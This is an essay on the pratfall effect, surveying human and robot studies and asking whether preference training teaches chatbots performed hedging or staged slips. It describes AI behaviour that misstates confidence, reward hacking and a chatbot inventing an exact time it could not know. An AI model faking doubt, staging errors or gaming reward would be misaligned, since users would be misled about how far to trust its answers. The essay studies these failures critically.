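# Why users sometimes like a flawed AI more, and what that means for training AI to be honest

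## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A small blunder can make a highly competent person more likeable and a mediocre person less so. Psychologists call this the pratfall effect, after an experiment that Elliot Aronson and colleagues published in 1966, and researchers have since looked for a similar effect in how people react to robots and chatbots. The effect matters for AI because developers train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers and pushing the chatbot towards the kind they pick. If people warm to a chatbot that fumbles or sounds unsure, this training might teach it to do so even on questions it would otherwise have got right. An honest chatbot expresses doubt in proportion to its real chance of being wrong.

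### One question, four answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" to illustrate how the same fact sounds with and without expressed doubt. A chatbot could give the correct answer, Nouakchott, in at least four ways.

- The plain answer: "It's Nouakchott."
- The honest hedge: "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure." If the user repeats the question ten times, this chatbot names Nouakchott six times and other cities four times.
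- The charm hedge: "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure." This chatbot names Nouakchott every single time. The doubt is there because doubtful-sounding answers went down well in training.
- The staged slip: "It's Nouadhibou. No, sorry, that's the second city! It's Nouakchott." This chatbot could have given the right city straight away, and slips of this kind went down well in training.

The honest hedge and the charm hedge use the same words, so a reader can't tell them apart from the transcript alone. They differ in the chatbot's intrinsic confidence, which is how sure it is by some measure other than its own words. One such measure is how often the chatbot gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, but it is imperfect because a chatbot can name the same wrong city ten times out of ten.

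A hedge is a phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. Zhou and colleagues call hedges "weakeners", a term from linguistics, and contrast them with "strengtheners" such as "I'm 100% certain". The sample phrases in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) range from "doubt that" to "almost certain", so a hedge can be very slight.

Calibrated honesty means matching the confidence of a claim's wording to the chance that the claim is right. The plain answer meets this standard if the chatbot is reliable on this question; if it isn't, the honest hedge does. Anthropic asks for this in the published guidance for its chatbot, Claude, which should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". That rules out false modesty as well as bluster. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also includes honesty and transparency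 among the five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which describes how it wants its models to behave.

Performed hedging, which some people call hedging theater, is hedging that does not reflect the system's real chance of being wrong. The charm hedge is an example. A performed mistake is an error that the system could have avoided but made because training rewarded errors of that kind or because someone asked for them. A corrected slip is a small error that the speaker notices and fixes in the same conversation, and a staged slip is a corrected slip that is also a performed mistake. Many corrected slips are genuine, because a chatbot writes its answer piece by piece and can make an error before correcting it in later text.

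"Performed" describes what a behaviour responds to and does not imply an intention to deceive, or any intention at all. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training incentives can produce output that works like deception without a deceiver behind it. The argument borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a training process that rewards only the impression an answer makes can run without any check on whether the answer is true. For the charm hedge, then, the useful test is whether it would vanish if people stopped rewarding it, or grow if the question got harder. This test is about causes, so one can apply it without settling whether chatbots have intentions.

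Anthropic's guidance uses a similar-looking term, "performative assertion", for something different. It means a statement that both sides know is not a sincere first-person claim, such as a line in a role-play, and it breaks no honesty rule. If a user asks for a bumbling character and gets one, nobody has been misled. With the staged slip on Mauritania, the user doesn't know it is staged, so they take it for a real mistake and form a false picture of the chatbot.

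People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Drawing on the linguistics literature, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that speakers hedge to be polite and to protect their credibility in case they turn out wrong, and that they hedge more with a boss or a teacher. Someone who is quite sure you misunderstood a paragraph may still say, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph." A listener who knows the speaker can often allow for this, but it is harder with a chatbot, whose reasons for hedging depend on its training.

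Wording alone can still hint at a problem. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) examined 150 human essays and 75 essays from four AI models for "performed hesitancy", phrases that sound uncertain but give no evidence or definite limit. The models used roughly one such phrase for every nine sentences, about twice the human rate. Their prompts had told them to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this instruction lowered the count, but it seems just as likely to have raised it. Because his method examines only the text and does not measure intrinsic confidence, it could not distinguish honest hedges from those used for charm.

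### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each and about 70 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only 50 are right and underconfident if 95 are. A habit of hedging to seem charming leads to underconfidence.

Calibration is a property of a batch of answers. A single answer given at 70% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither result shows that 70% was the wrong number. Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. Suppose a chatbot is certain to get 40 of 100 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 60, so it gets about 70 right overall. It could attach "70%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the user would have no idea which answers to check. A more useful chatbot would state 100% on the 40 and 50%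 on the 60. Similarly, if a chatbot adds the same hedge to every answer, the user can't tell from the hedge which answers are less reliable.

The confidence a model reports as a number can also differ from the confidence its wording conveys. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but words every reply as "The answer is X." The reported confidence matches the model's accuracy, but anyone who reads only the words gets no warning that 30% of the answers are wrong.

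To check whether words are calibrated, someone has to turn them into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asks people to rate how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100. In its printed examples, five people rated a sentence beginning "If I recall correctly, it might have been" between 45 and 65. They rated a plain, unhedged statement between 70 and 85, and one beginning "I'm positive" between 85 and 95. So a plain statement already sounds fairly confident, and readers of the same hedge can differ by 20 points. A ten-point gap between a hedge and a model's accuracy is therefore too small to show that the hedge is performed. The gap is much larger for the charm hedge, which the chatbot uses on a question it never misses.

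### Being liked, seeming human, being trusted, being chosen

Researchers who study flawed machines measure several things. Liking is how warmly people feel towards the system, and enjoyment is how pleasant they found the interaction. Perceived humanness is how much the system seems like a person, and perceived competence is how capable it seems. Trust is the willingness to depend on the system, which a study can record as a rating or as behaviour. Choice is which of two answers a person picks after seeing both.

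A single staged slip could move these reactions in different directions. A user might find the Nouadhibou fumble funny and human, but rate the chatbot as less competent and double-check its next answer. If the same user saw the fumble and the plain answer side by side, they might pick the plain one because it is shorter. These reactions are compatible, and similar splits can occur without a mistake. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human preferences, notes that a model that replies too fast can strike users as less intelligent, even though they want their answers sooner.

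More trust in an AI isn't necessarily better. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. In one version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty and about as often when it made a plain statement, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it hedged. In a second version, with new players and feedback after each round, Marvin hedged exactly when it was wrong. The players learned to ignore almost every hedged answer, which helped them make the right decision 97% of the time.

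The game also shows roughly how much harm hedges do when they don't track error. In another version, Marvin hedged on five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 66% in the miscalibrated rounds, then recovered to 98% once the hedges became accurate. When Marvin was instead sure of himself on five wrong answers, players averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds but only 86% afterwards, so misplaced certainty did more lasting damage. The exact figures deserve little weight, because these were groups of 25 answering questions about capital cities, and the researchers dropped the worst-scoring fifth to screen out careless players. The game measured reliance, not whether anyone liked Marvin more for hedging.

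The training described next uses one of these outcomes, the choice of one answer over another. An experiment in which people like a clumsy robot more is therefore evidence about training only to the extent that liking affects which answer people choose.

### How preferences become behaviour

Preference-based training moves a model towards responses that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. It usually begins with a chatbot that can already follow instructions. The developer has it write two responses to the same prompt, and a person rates which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce this rating to a simple A or B. Both responses may be wrong, and the person may simply have picked the clearer or less wrong one.

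People cannot judge the enormous number of responses that training requires, so the developer builds a stand-in. A reward model is a model trained on human choices that scores responses during preference-based training. It is typically a language model with a small extra part that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward. The standard way to connect rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

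$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. The developer adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

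The formula has no term for accuracy. Accuracy can affect the reward only if the people choosing notice errors and mind them. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it has no access to the chatbot's intrinsic confidence. The honest hedge and the charm hedge use the same words to answer the same question, so they get the same reward.

In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This step can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose, for illustration, that people pick the charm hedge over the plain answer 55 times in 100, and that the chatbot starts out giving the two answers equally often. By the formula, the hedge has a reward lead of about 0.2. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the hedged answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$,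 where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a factor of about 7.4, and the chatbot now hedges 88% of the time. If people instead prefer the plain answer 55 to 45, the chatbot hedges only about 12% of the time, and honest hedges become rarer along with charm hedges.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward in a way its designers did not want. Sometimes this happens because the reward model mispredicts what people prefer. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens (odd fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. A charm hedge that people really do prefer would be a more awkward case, because the reward model would be predicting their preferences correctly, and a more accurate one would make the problem worse.

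### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that training on preferences rewards models for appearing fallible. The pratfall effect and the human habit of hedging to be polite both suggest this. Lambert lists hedging, self-doubt and over-apologising among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. If this prediction is right, preference-trained chatbots should be underconfident, hedging on answers they reliably get right.

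The rival prediction is that training on human ratings rewards a show of certainty. DeVilling argues for this because raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, though the essay makes a philosophical case with illustrations and no new measurements. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect and found that the people whose choices train reward models are biased against hedged text. Lambert also describes models that learn to give long, confident-sounding answers, which score well but help no more than before. If this prediction is right, the chatbot would become overconfident and answer without hedging on questions it often gets wrong.

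The cleanest test keeps the fact the same, changes only the wording, and records which version people choose. A second test compares a model's hedges with its errors before and after preference training. The predictions may be compatible, since a chatbot can have a humble manner and still make reckless claims. DeVilling reproduces a conversation from October 2024 in which a chatbot with no access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user questioned this, it apologised and admitted that it had no way of knowing.

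## Experiments on people who blunder

### The spilled coffee

The pratfall effect comes from a two-page report, *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, Willerman and Floyd, 1966). In the experiment, 48 male students at the University of Minnesota each heard a tape-recorded interview with a man supposedly trying out for the university's team on *College Bowl*, an American quiz show for college students. The same actor played the man in every recording.

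In half of the recordings, the man got 92% of a set of hard questions right and told the interviewer that at school he had been an honours student, edited the yearbook and run on the track team. In the other half, he got 30% right and said he had earned average grades, proofread the yearbook and tried but failed to join the track team. Some recordings of each version ended with a clatter and the scrape of a chair, as he cried out that he had spilled coffee all over his new suit. The students then answered several questions about how much they liked him, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

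| Contestant | No spill | Spill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% right | 20.8 | 30.2 | +9.4 |
| 30% right | 17.8 | −2.5 | −20.3 |

The same spill made the strong contestant more likeable and the weak one much less likeable. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (the spill) depends on another (the contestant's ability).

Without a spill, students liked the strong contestant only three points more than the weak one. The spill lowered the weak contestant's score by about twice as much as it raised the strong contestant's. If a machine's blunders worked in the same proportions, more than two-thirds of its users would have to think it superior before a blunder raised its average score. That fraction is very rough because there were only about 12 students per version, but it does suggest that a blunder is risky for anyone whose audience isn't already impressed.

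Aronson and colleagues had predicted the pattern. They conjectured that people may see a superior person as superhuman and therefore distant, and that a blunder makes him seem more human. This fitted earlier work on small groups by the social psychologist Robert Bales, who found that the member with the best ideas was often not the best liked. The conjecture explains the strong contestant's gain better than the weak contestant's loss, because a man who gets 30% right would not have seemed superhuman before the blunder.

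Popular accounts often claim more than the experiment showed. The Minnesota students rated how much they liked one man, and didn't have to choose between two or rely on either of them for anything. An article carried by the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* predicts that if an employer interviewed two equally qualified candidates for a manager's job, and one spilled coffee on the new floor on his way out, he would get the job.

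### Who is listening, and how bad the spill is

Follow-up experiments suggested that the effect depends on the listener. Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970), in *To Err Is Humanizing Sometimes*, grouped participants by self-esteem and presented them with a competent or an incompetent man, who either did or didn't blunder. Participants with average self-esteem liked the competent man more if he blundered, while those with high or low self-esteem liked him less.

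Psychologists have suggested a reason for each of the two exceptions. Confident people may see a competent man as an equal, so his blunder reflects badly on them too. People with low self-esteem may expect others to outshine them and prefer someone to look up to. Both reasons sound plausible, but psychologists proposed them after seeing the result.

Aronson's original listeners were all men. Deaux (1972), in *To Err Is Humanizing: But Sex Makes a Difference*, varied the sex of both the listener and the person they judged. Most men preferred the highly competent man who blundered, while women tended to prefer the highly competent person of either sex who didn't. The World Economic Forum's *Showing off your flaws could make you more successful. Here's why* (2018) applies this to marketing, suggesting that brands that sell to men consider admitting their weaknesses. But Deaux's experiment wasn't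 about brands, and spilling a drink is quite different from admitting a weakness.

Mettee and Wilkins (1972), in *When Similarity "Hurts"*, varied the size of the blunder and measured liking separately from respect. In the minor version, listeners heard a cup spill and the man react with anguish, much as in the 1966 experiment. In the major version, the interviewer turned hostile and the man apologised profusely. After the minor spill, liking for the able man dipped, but not significantly, and respect for him fell slightly. The major spill significantly raised liking for him and left respect about the same. Liking for the less able man fell in both versions, and fell more in the major one.

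The version closest to the original experiment did not reproduce the able man's gain in likability, which weakens the evidence for the pratfall effect. Listeners liked him more after the accident only when an interviewer was nasty about it. They may have been taking his side against a bully, in which case his clumsiness had little to do with their liking him more.

Mettee and Wilkins were mainly interested in how the blunderer's ability compared with the listener's own. An ordinary student who hears someone of similar ability blunder may find the resemblance uncomfortable, and rate that person lower to create some distance. Kiesler and Goldberg (1968), in *A Multi-dimensional Approach to the Experimental Study of Interpersonal Attraction*, had already found something similar. When they told listeners that their attitudes were extremely similar to those of the man on the tape, a blunder lowered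 the listeners' opinion of him even if he was competent.

### Blunders inside and outside the skill being judged

Spilling coffee is unrelated to how much a person knows, unlike getting a *College Bowl* question wrong, so there is no obvious reason the two mistakes should have the same effect. *The Effects of a Social Blunder and a Task-Related Blunder* (1970), a thesis from North Texas State University, was designed to compare the two kinds of mistake in a highly competent person and an average one.

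In *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, Jones (1987) coined the terms "peripheral blunder", for one outside the skill that people are judging, and "central blunder", for one within it. Jones proposed that peripheral blunders were more likely than central ones to make someone more attractive.

The proposal is sensible, but Jones's own experiment produced odd results. Participants rated how much they liked, respected and admired incompetent, competent and superior contestants in a *College Bowl* task, some of whom had a mishap with a computer. The mishap improved all three ratings for the incompetent and competent contestants, but not for the superior ones. This is nearly the reverse of the 1966 result, where a blunder made people like the superior man more and the mediocre man less.

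Jones also tested the opposite of a blunder, a flash of unusual insight, and it raised liking for the same two groups. If both have the same effect, the blunder probably doesn't raise liking by making anyone seem more ordinary. Perhaps people already liked the superior contestants so much that their scores had little room to rise. Or perhaps any vivid event makes an otherwise forgettable contestant more appealing.

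No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 1966 experiment in recent years, or a preregistered one at any time. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.) *Does incidental pride increase competency evaluation of others who appear careless?* (Saito, Motoki and colleagues, 2019) contains the closest modern test, though it mainly examined whether feeling proud changes how people judge others.

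Seventy-nine students at Tohoku University in Japan read about three smart men who each had an accident with coffee. One carelessly spilled it on the floor, another carelessly spilled it all over himself, and the third got covered in it because someone bumped into him. The students rated each man's warmth, competence and attractiveness on seven-point scales. The man who spilled coffee on the floor averaged 4.83, the man who was bumped 4.59, and the man who carelessly spilled it on himself 4.37.

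The most informative comparison is between the two men who got wet, because they differ only in whose fault it was. The careless man scored lower than the man somebody bumped, which is the opposite of what the pratfall effect predicts for a smart person. The man who spilled coffee on the floor scored higher than the bumped man, but he also stayed dry, and every student read about him first, which may have helped him.

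The experiment couldn't have reproduced the 1966 interaction anyway, because every description included an accident and none was of a mediocre person. Saito and colleagues concluded that their results "did not completely confirm" the blunder effect. They suspect that the emotional reaction matters, since earlier listeners heard the man's anguish and their own participants read only a bare description. Their two later experiments were larger and preregistered, but tested the effect of pride rather than the blunder.

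Anyone who applies the pratfall effect to machines is starting from a sixty-year-old finding, and the results have differed almost every time someone changed the listener or the blunder.

### Why a blunder might help

Aronson and colleagues explained the effect by suggesting that a blunder makes a highly competent person more approachable. If they are right, a blunder should help a machine that people find cold or intimidating, and do little for a chatbot that already jokes and makes small talk. For a blunder to help, users would also have to think of the machine as something like a person, which they don't do with a pocket calculator, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

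Being around someone much better than you can be unpleasant, and seeing them slip may make the comparison easier to bear. *Mitigating Malicious Envy* (Brooks, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports three online experiments and a field experiment with entrepreneurs, which found that successful people could reduce malicious envy, a destructive feeling towards someone who is doing better, by revealing their failures. This is good evidence that failures can make a comparison less unpleasant, but the outcome was envy rather than liking, and telling people about an old failure isn't the same as blundering in front of them.

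Relief would make a flawed machine more likable mainly to users who compare themselves with it. A professional translator might enjoy seeing a chatbot fumble an idiom, but a tourist who just wants to read the menu would have no reason to feel relieved. Relief should also be greatest among people with low self-esteem, since comparisons presumably hurt them most. But Helmreich and colleagues found that these people preferred the competent man when he didn't blunder, which counts against at least the simplest form of this explanation.

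A blunder might also make a brilliant person seem more similar to the listener, and people tend to like those who resemble them in ability. In one experiment, 80 students took a difficult vocabulary test, and each later saw a stranger's answers. They liked the stranger more when 83% of the answers matched their own than when 17% did. If similarity explains the effect, a machine should benefit only from mistakes that people also make, such as a typing error or a forgotten name, and not from inventing a court case. But Kiesler and Goldberg found that similarity can also repel, which may be why the weak contestant lost so much appeal. An explanation that allows for both outcomes is hard to disprove unless it specifies in advance when each will happen.

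Amusement may also explain part of the effect, since spilling coffee over a new suit is funny and people often like someone who makes them laugh. It can't explain all of it, because the weak contestant's spill was just as funny and he lost 20 points. If amusement were the main cause, a poor AI would benefit from a slip as much as a good one, and the benefit would fade with repetition until the slips might well annoy users.

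*The impression management benefits of humorous self disclosures* (2020) examines the idea that a joke can reduce the harm of disclosing something negative, partly by making people doubt that the disclosure is true. If this also happens with chatbots, one that jokes about its own unreliability might stay likeable while its users ignore a warning they should take seriously.

*Losses as Modulators of Attention* (Yechiam and Hochman, 2013) offers another explanation, which is that a mishap makes people pay more attention, so they notice more clearly that the strong contestant is strong and the weak contestant is weak. This explains both halves of the 1966 result, which approachability doesn't, but it does not easily explain why Jones's incompetent contestants gained from their mishap. Under this explanation, people would scrutinize an AI more closely after it made a mistake, and the AI would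 benefit only if its other answers were good.

### Why a wrong answer is different

Listeners had heard the strong contestant get nearly every question right before he spilled his coffee. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, used a similar order in a shopping experiment. They offered students a chocolate bar and described its good points, then told some of them that it was broken. Students about to take an exam were twice as likely to buy the bar if they learned of the flaw, while students strolling at leisure were half as likely.

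The proposed explanation is that distracted people form a good first impression and use it as a reference point, and a small flaw they notice later strengthens that impression. People who are thinking carefully simply treat the flaw as a negative. This result is particularly relevant to preference-based training because it is about what people choose rather than whom they like. It suggests that the effect of a small flaw on a rater's choice could depend on how carefully the rater is reading.

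The spilled coffee also had nothing to do with the quiz. Robot research contains a similar contrast. *Understandable Robots* (2022) cites an experiment by Mirnig and colleagues in which people liked a robot more after an error unrelated to its task, and one by Ragni and colleagues in which a robot that made errors seemed less competent and less reliable. A popular counterexample is President John F. Kennedy, whose approval ratings rose after a blunder central to his job, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But the public often rallies behind a leader in a crisis, even one the leader caused, so the case is weak evidence that blunders central to a person's job are endearing.

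Finally, the coffee landed on the contestant's own suit, so the spill didn't harm the listeners. The blunders in the later experiments didn't harm the people judging them either. These experiments therefore offer no evidence that people warm to someone whose mistake harms them.

A chatbot's wrong answer to a user's question is a central blunder, because answering is the skill the user cares about, and the user suffers the consequences of acting on the answer. The user also may not have seen much proof of competence beforehand. Often the error can't charm the user as a pratfall would, because the user doesn't notice it. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania, for example, probably can't tell that Nouadhibou is wrong.

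The staged slip avoids some of these problems. The chatbot corrects itself at once, so the user notices the error and loses only a moment. But the slip is still a mistake about what the user asked, and a corrected typing error would be more like the spilled coffee.

Hedging is even less like the blunders in these experiments, because saying "I'm not sure" about a quiz answer bears directly on whether the answer is right, and spilling coffee does not. The experiments on people therefore give some reason to think that users might like a chatbot more for a harmless slip, but almost none to think that they would like it more for sounding unsure.

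## Experiments with robots that make mistakes

### The Salzburg experiment

*To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), a study at the University of Salzburg, is the most direct test of the pratfall effect on a machine. In it, 45 people each spent about 12 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Most were students with little or no experience of robots. NAO interviewed them about robots and then asked them to build things out of LEGO, while a researcher hidden behind a bookshelf controlled it.

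The NAO robot made no mistakes with 24 people and eight with each of the other 21. Four of these mistakes broke the conventions of conversation. NAO fell silent for 15 seconds twice, cut off an answer once, and once told people to throw three blocks on the floor. The other four looked like technical faults. NAO stopped mid-word, repeated a question six times, got stuck on the word "yellow", and kept failing to grasp a LEGO board the participant held out. Afterwards, everyone rated the robot on five-point scales.

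| Rating (1 to 5) | With errors | Without errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 4.30 | 3.93 | 0.044 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 | 3.23 | 0.723 |
| Human-likeness | 1.97 | 2.33 | 0.109 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the errors had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and only the result for liking met that standard. Mirnig and colleagues concluded that their work "successfully proves the existence" of the pratfall effect in human-robot interaction, which is far too strong a claim.

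Testing three ratings gives three chances of a significant result by chance alone. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, to about 0.017 here, and the result for liking doesn't meet it. The correction is arguably too strict, since Mirnig and colleagues had predicted the gain in liking. But even without the correction, the averages and spreads they report are compatible with anything from almost no gain to about three-quarters of a point.

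The experiment also left out half of the 1966 design. Every participant met a robot of the same ability, and it isn't clear whether that robot was more like the strong quiz contestant or the weak one. NAO only asked questions and handed out building tasks, so it had no chance to demonstrate high ability, and even the people who saw no errors rated its intelligence at only 3.23. If anything, that makes it more like the weak contestant, whom people liked less after the blunder. But people may think of robots in general as superior. When NAO asked participants to describe robots, only one said that they often make errors.

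The human-likeness ratings also fit poorly with Aronson's idea that a blunder humanises a superior person. NAO scored 0.36 points lower on human-likeness when it made errors, almost exactly as much as it gained in liking. The drop could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that errors humanised the robot. One participant said that it would have been scary if everything had gone smoothly, because that would be "too human-like". They seem to have welcomed the errors because they showed that NAO was only a machine.

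Amusement may be a simpler explanation. The researchers watched videos of people with the faulty robot and counted 59 smiles, laughs and giggles in response to its errors. They didn't do the same for the flawless robot, so we can't tell how much of the smiling was about the errors. When asked about the mistakes, ten people said something positive, such as "funny" or "friendly", and seven said something negative, including one who had worried that the mistake was their own.

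### Wrong gestures, lost games and cheating

People can also like a robot that points the wrong way. Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013), in *To Err is Human(-like)*, asked people to put away nine kitchen items while a Honda humanoid robot told them where each one went. The robot stood still for one group and made gestures that matched its words for another. For a third group, 11 of its 21 gestures didn't match its words, so it might say "put it up there" while pointing down.

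People liked the gesturing robot more than the motionless one and thought it more human, particularly when some of its gestures were wrong. But the wrong gestures also led them to put more items in the wrong place. Because the comparison was with a robot that never moved, much of the effect may have come from movement rather than error.

This result seems to conflict with Mirnig's on whether errors make a robot seem human, but the two teams measured different things. Salem and colleagues used a list of ten human traits that included "distractible", "nervous" and "impatient", so a robot that keeps pointing the wrong way could easily rate as more human because it seems distractible. Mirnig's team used a scale from "fake" to "natural", and a robot that says "yellow, yellow, yellow" sounds unnatural. A mistake may therefore make a robot seem more human if it's the kind a flustered person would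 make, though nobody has directly compared such mistakes with more mechanical ones.

Ragni and colleagues (2016), in *Errare humanum est*, had people compete against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. As Mirnig and colleagues report, participants thought the error-prone robot less competent, reliable and intelligent than the flawless one, but enjoyed the interaction more. They also did significantly worse on the tasks when facing it. Their enjoyment isn't very surprising, since the robot was their opponent and its mistakes could only help them. It's less clear why they did worse, but perhaps they didn't try as hard against a weak rival.

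If these players had chosen the robot they had more fun with, they would have picked the one they considered less capable and performed worse against. A developer who collected only their choices would not have learned about either drawback.

Short and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors with a robot that sometimes cheated, either by announcing a different gesture from the one it had made or by changing its gesture. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, reports that players talked more to the cheating robot than to the fair one. They tended to take the false announcement for a malfunction, and it often confused them. But they saw the changed gesture as deliberate cheating, and reacted with surprise, amusement and occasionally anger.

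The robot won unfairly either way, so people's reactions seem to have depended on whether they thought it had cheated on purpose. Similarly, a user might find a chatbot's slip endearing if they think it was an accident, but might be angry to learn that it was staged. The experiment measured how much people engaged with the robot rather than how much they liked it, and people can engage with a robot by shouting at it for cheating.

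The timing of a mistake may also matter. In *A robot's slip of the tongue* (2015), Gompei and Umemuro had a NAO robot make speech errors either the day people first met it or the next day. According to Honig and Oron-Gilad, errors on the first day did not change how familiar the robot seemed, but a first error on the second day made it seem moderately more familiar. Mirnig and colleagues add that early errors might make a robot seem less sincere. These findings fit the 1966 experiment, in which the spill also came late.

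However, people can find a robot more familiar without liking it more. Honig and Oron-Gilad also describe work by Lucas and colleagues, who found that errors later in a conversation made a robot less persuasive, particularly if it had been performing well. Perhaps a late error makes a robot both more familiar and less convincing.

Yasuda and Matsumoto built a robotic trashcan that spilled its rubbish, asked someone to pick it up and then bowed in thanks. Most people enjoyed the encounter, even though the robot had failed at its basic task of holding rubbish. The result is hard to interpret because the request for help and the bow may explain much of their enjoyment.

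*Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* (Björling, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 62 teenagers at schools in the north-western United States and lists "imperfection creates connection" among its themes. But the teenagers took turns operating the robots and knew when a classmate was at the controls, so some of the connection may have been with the classmate.

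### What people say about trust, and what they do

Errors usually lower trust, even when people stay friendly towards the robot. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had participants meet a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then made unusual requests, such as asking them to throw away someone else's post. People rated the erratic robot as less reliable, less trustworthy and less human, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as they were with the robot that behaved correctly.

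The Salzburg participants were just as obliging. Of the 19 with usable video, 17 threw the LEGO blocks on the floor when NAO told them to, and the other two bent down and placed them there. Robinette and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated emergency evacuation, where the vast majority of people followed a guide robot even though it had already behaved erratically.

A questionnaire about trust can therefore poorly predict what people will do. Someone may say they trust a chatbot less after it makes a mistake and still act on its next answer. If so, a staged mistake would not reliably make users more careful, which is one of the few benefits it might have had.

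Recent experiments mostly confirm that errors lower reported trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks. Their trust rose quickly after a success and dropped sharply after a failure. When the robot reacted to its own error with facial expressions and sounds, people felt better about the interaction but only partly regained their belief that the robot was reliable.

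Trust can also fall when an error barely affects the task. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (2025) describes a wearable robot that helps people grip objects and sometimes gets the grip wrong. Users rescued most of the failed grips themselves, without taking longer or finding the work harder. Their trust still fell significantly, but it recovered once the robot became reliable again.

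There is at least one exception. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), trust fell after a run without errors and rose after a run with them. Trust had risen further by the next measurement, so people may simply have been getting used to the robot.

*Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which found that characteristics of the robot, including how well it performed, affected trust more than characteristics of the person or the task did. There appears to be no comparable meta-analysis of robot errors and liking, and the evidence that errors make people like a robot more comes from a few small experiments that used different robots and questionnaires.

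### Errors that made robots less popular

In an online survey by Lee and colleagues (2010), a service robot's mistake badly damaged people's opinion of both the service and the robot. In another online survey, by Brooks, Begum and Yanco (2016), people who saw an autonomous robot fail rated it as less pleasing, competent and trustworthy than those who saw it succeed. A recovery attempt helped in both surveys. In the second, the benefit depended on the task, the severity of the failure and the risk involved.

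Apologising made Lee's robot seem more likeable and more competent. But Engelhardt and Hansson compared three ways for a robot to respond to its failure, and found that apologising scored lowest on likeability and that ignoring the failure often worked at least as well as trying to fix it. These results make it hard to predict whether admitting a mistake will make a robot more likeable.

One weakness of the two surveys is that the respondents never met the robot. They could judge its failure but couldn't enjoy the comedy of seeing a small robot stuck on one word, and perhaps people only like a robot's errors when they see them in person.

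More recent evidence suggests that a robot's errors can also make people like it less. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness*, Jorge and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house. In the faulty version, the robot broke eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and collected three out of order. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* that these failures reduced liking as well as trust. Giuliani's co-authors include Mirnig and Salem, whose earlier experiments are the main evidence that errors can make a robot more likeable.

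*Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence against the idea that errors make robots more likeable. The participants were 59 engineering students who had all used robots before. Thirty worked with a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes for them to arrange in a pattern. The other 29 steered a wheeled robot through a three-room maze, watching through its camera, and collected letters to form a word.

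Each student used four versions of the same robot. Two polite versions greeted the student on a screen and let them choose which cube or room came next, while two strict versions only gave instructions. One polite version and one strict version made errors, and the other two worked correctly. After every round, the students rated their enjoyment, satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5. The table gives the medians, or middle ratings.

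| Version | Arm: enjoyment | Arm: satisfaction | Arm: trust | Wheeled: enjoyment | Wheeled: satisfaction | Wheeled: trust |
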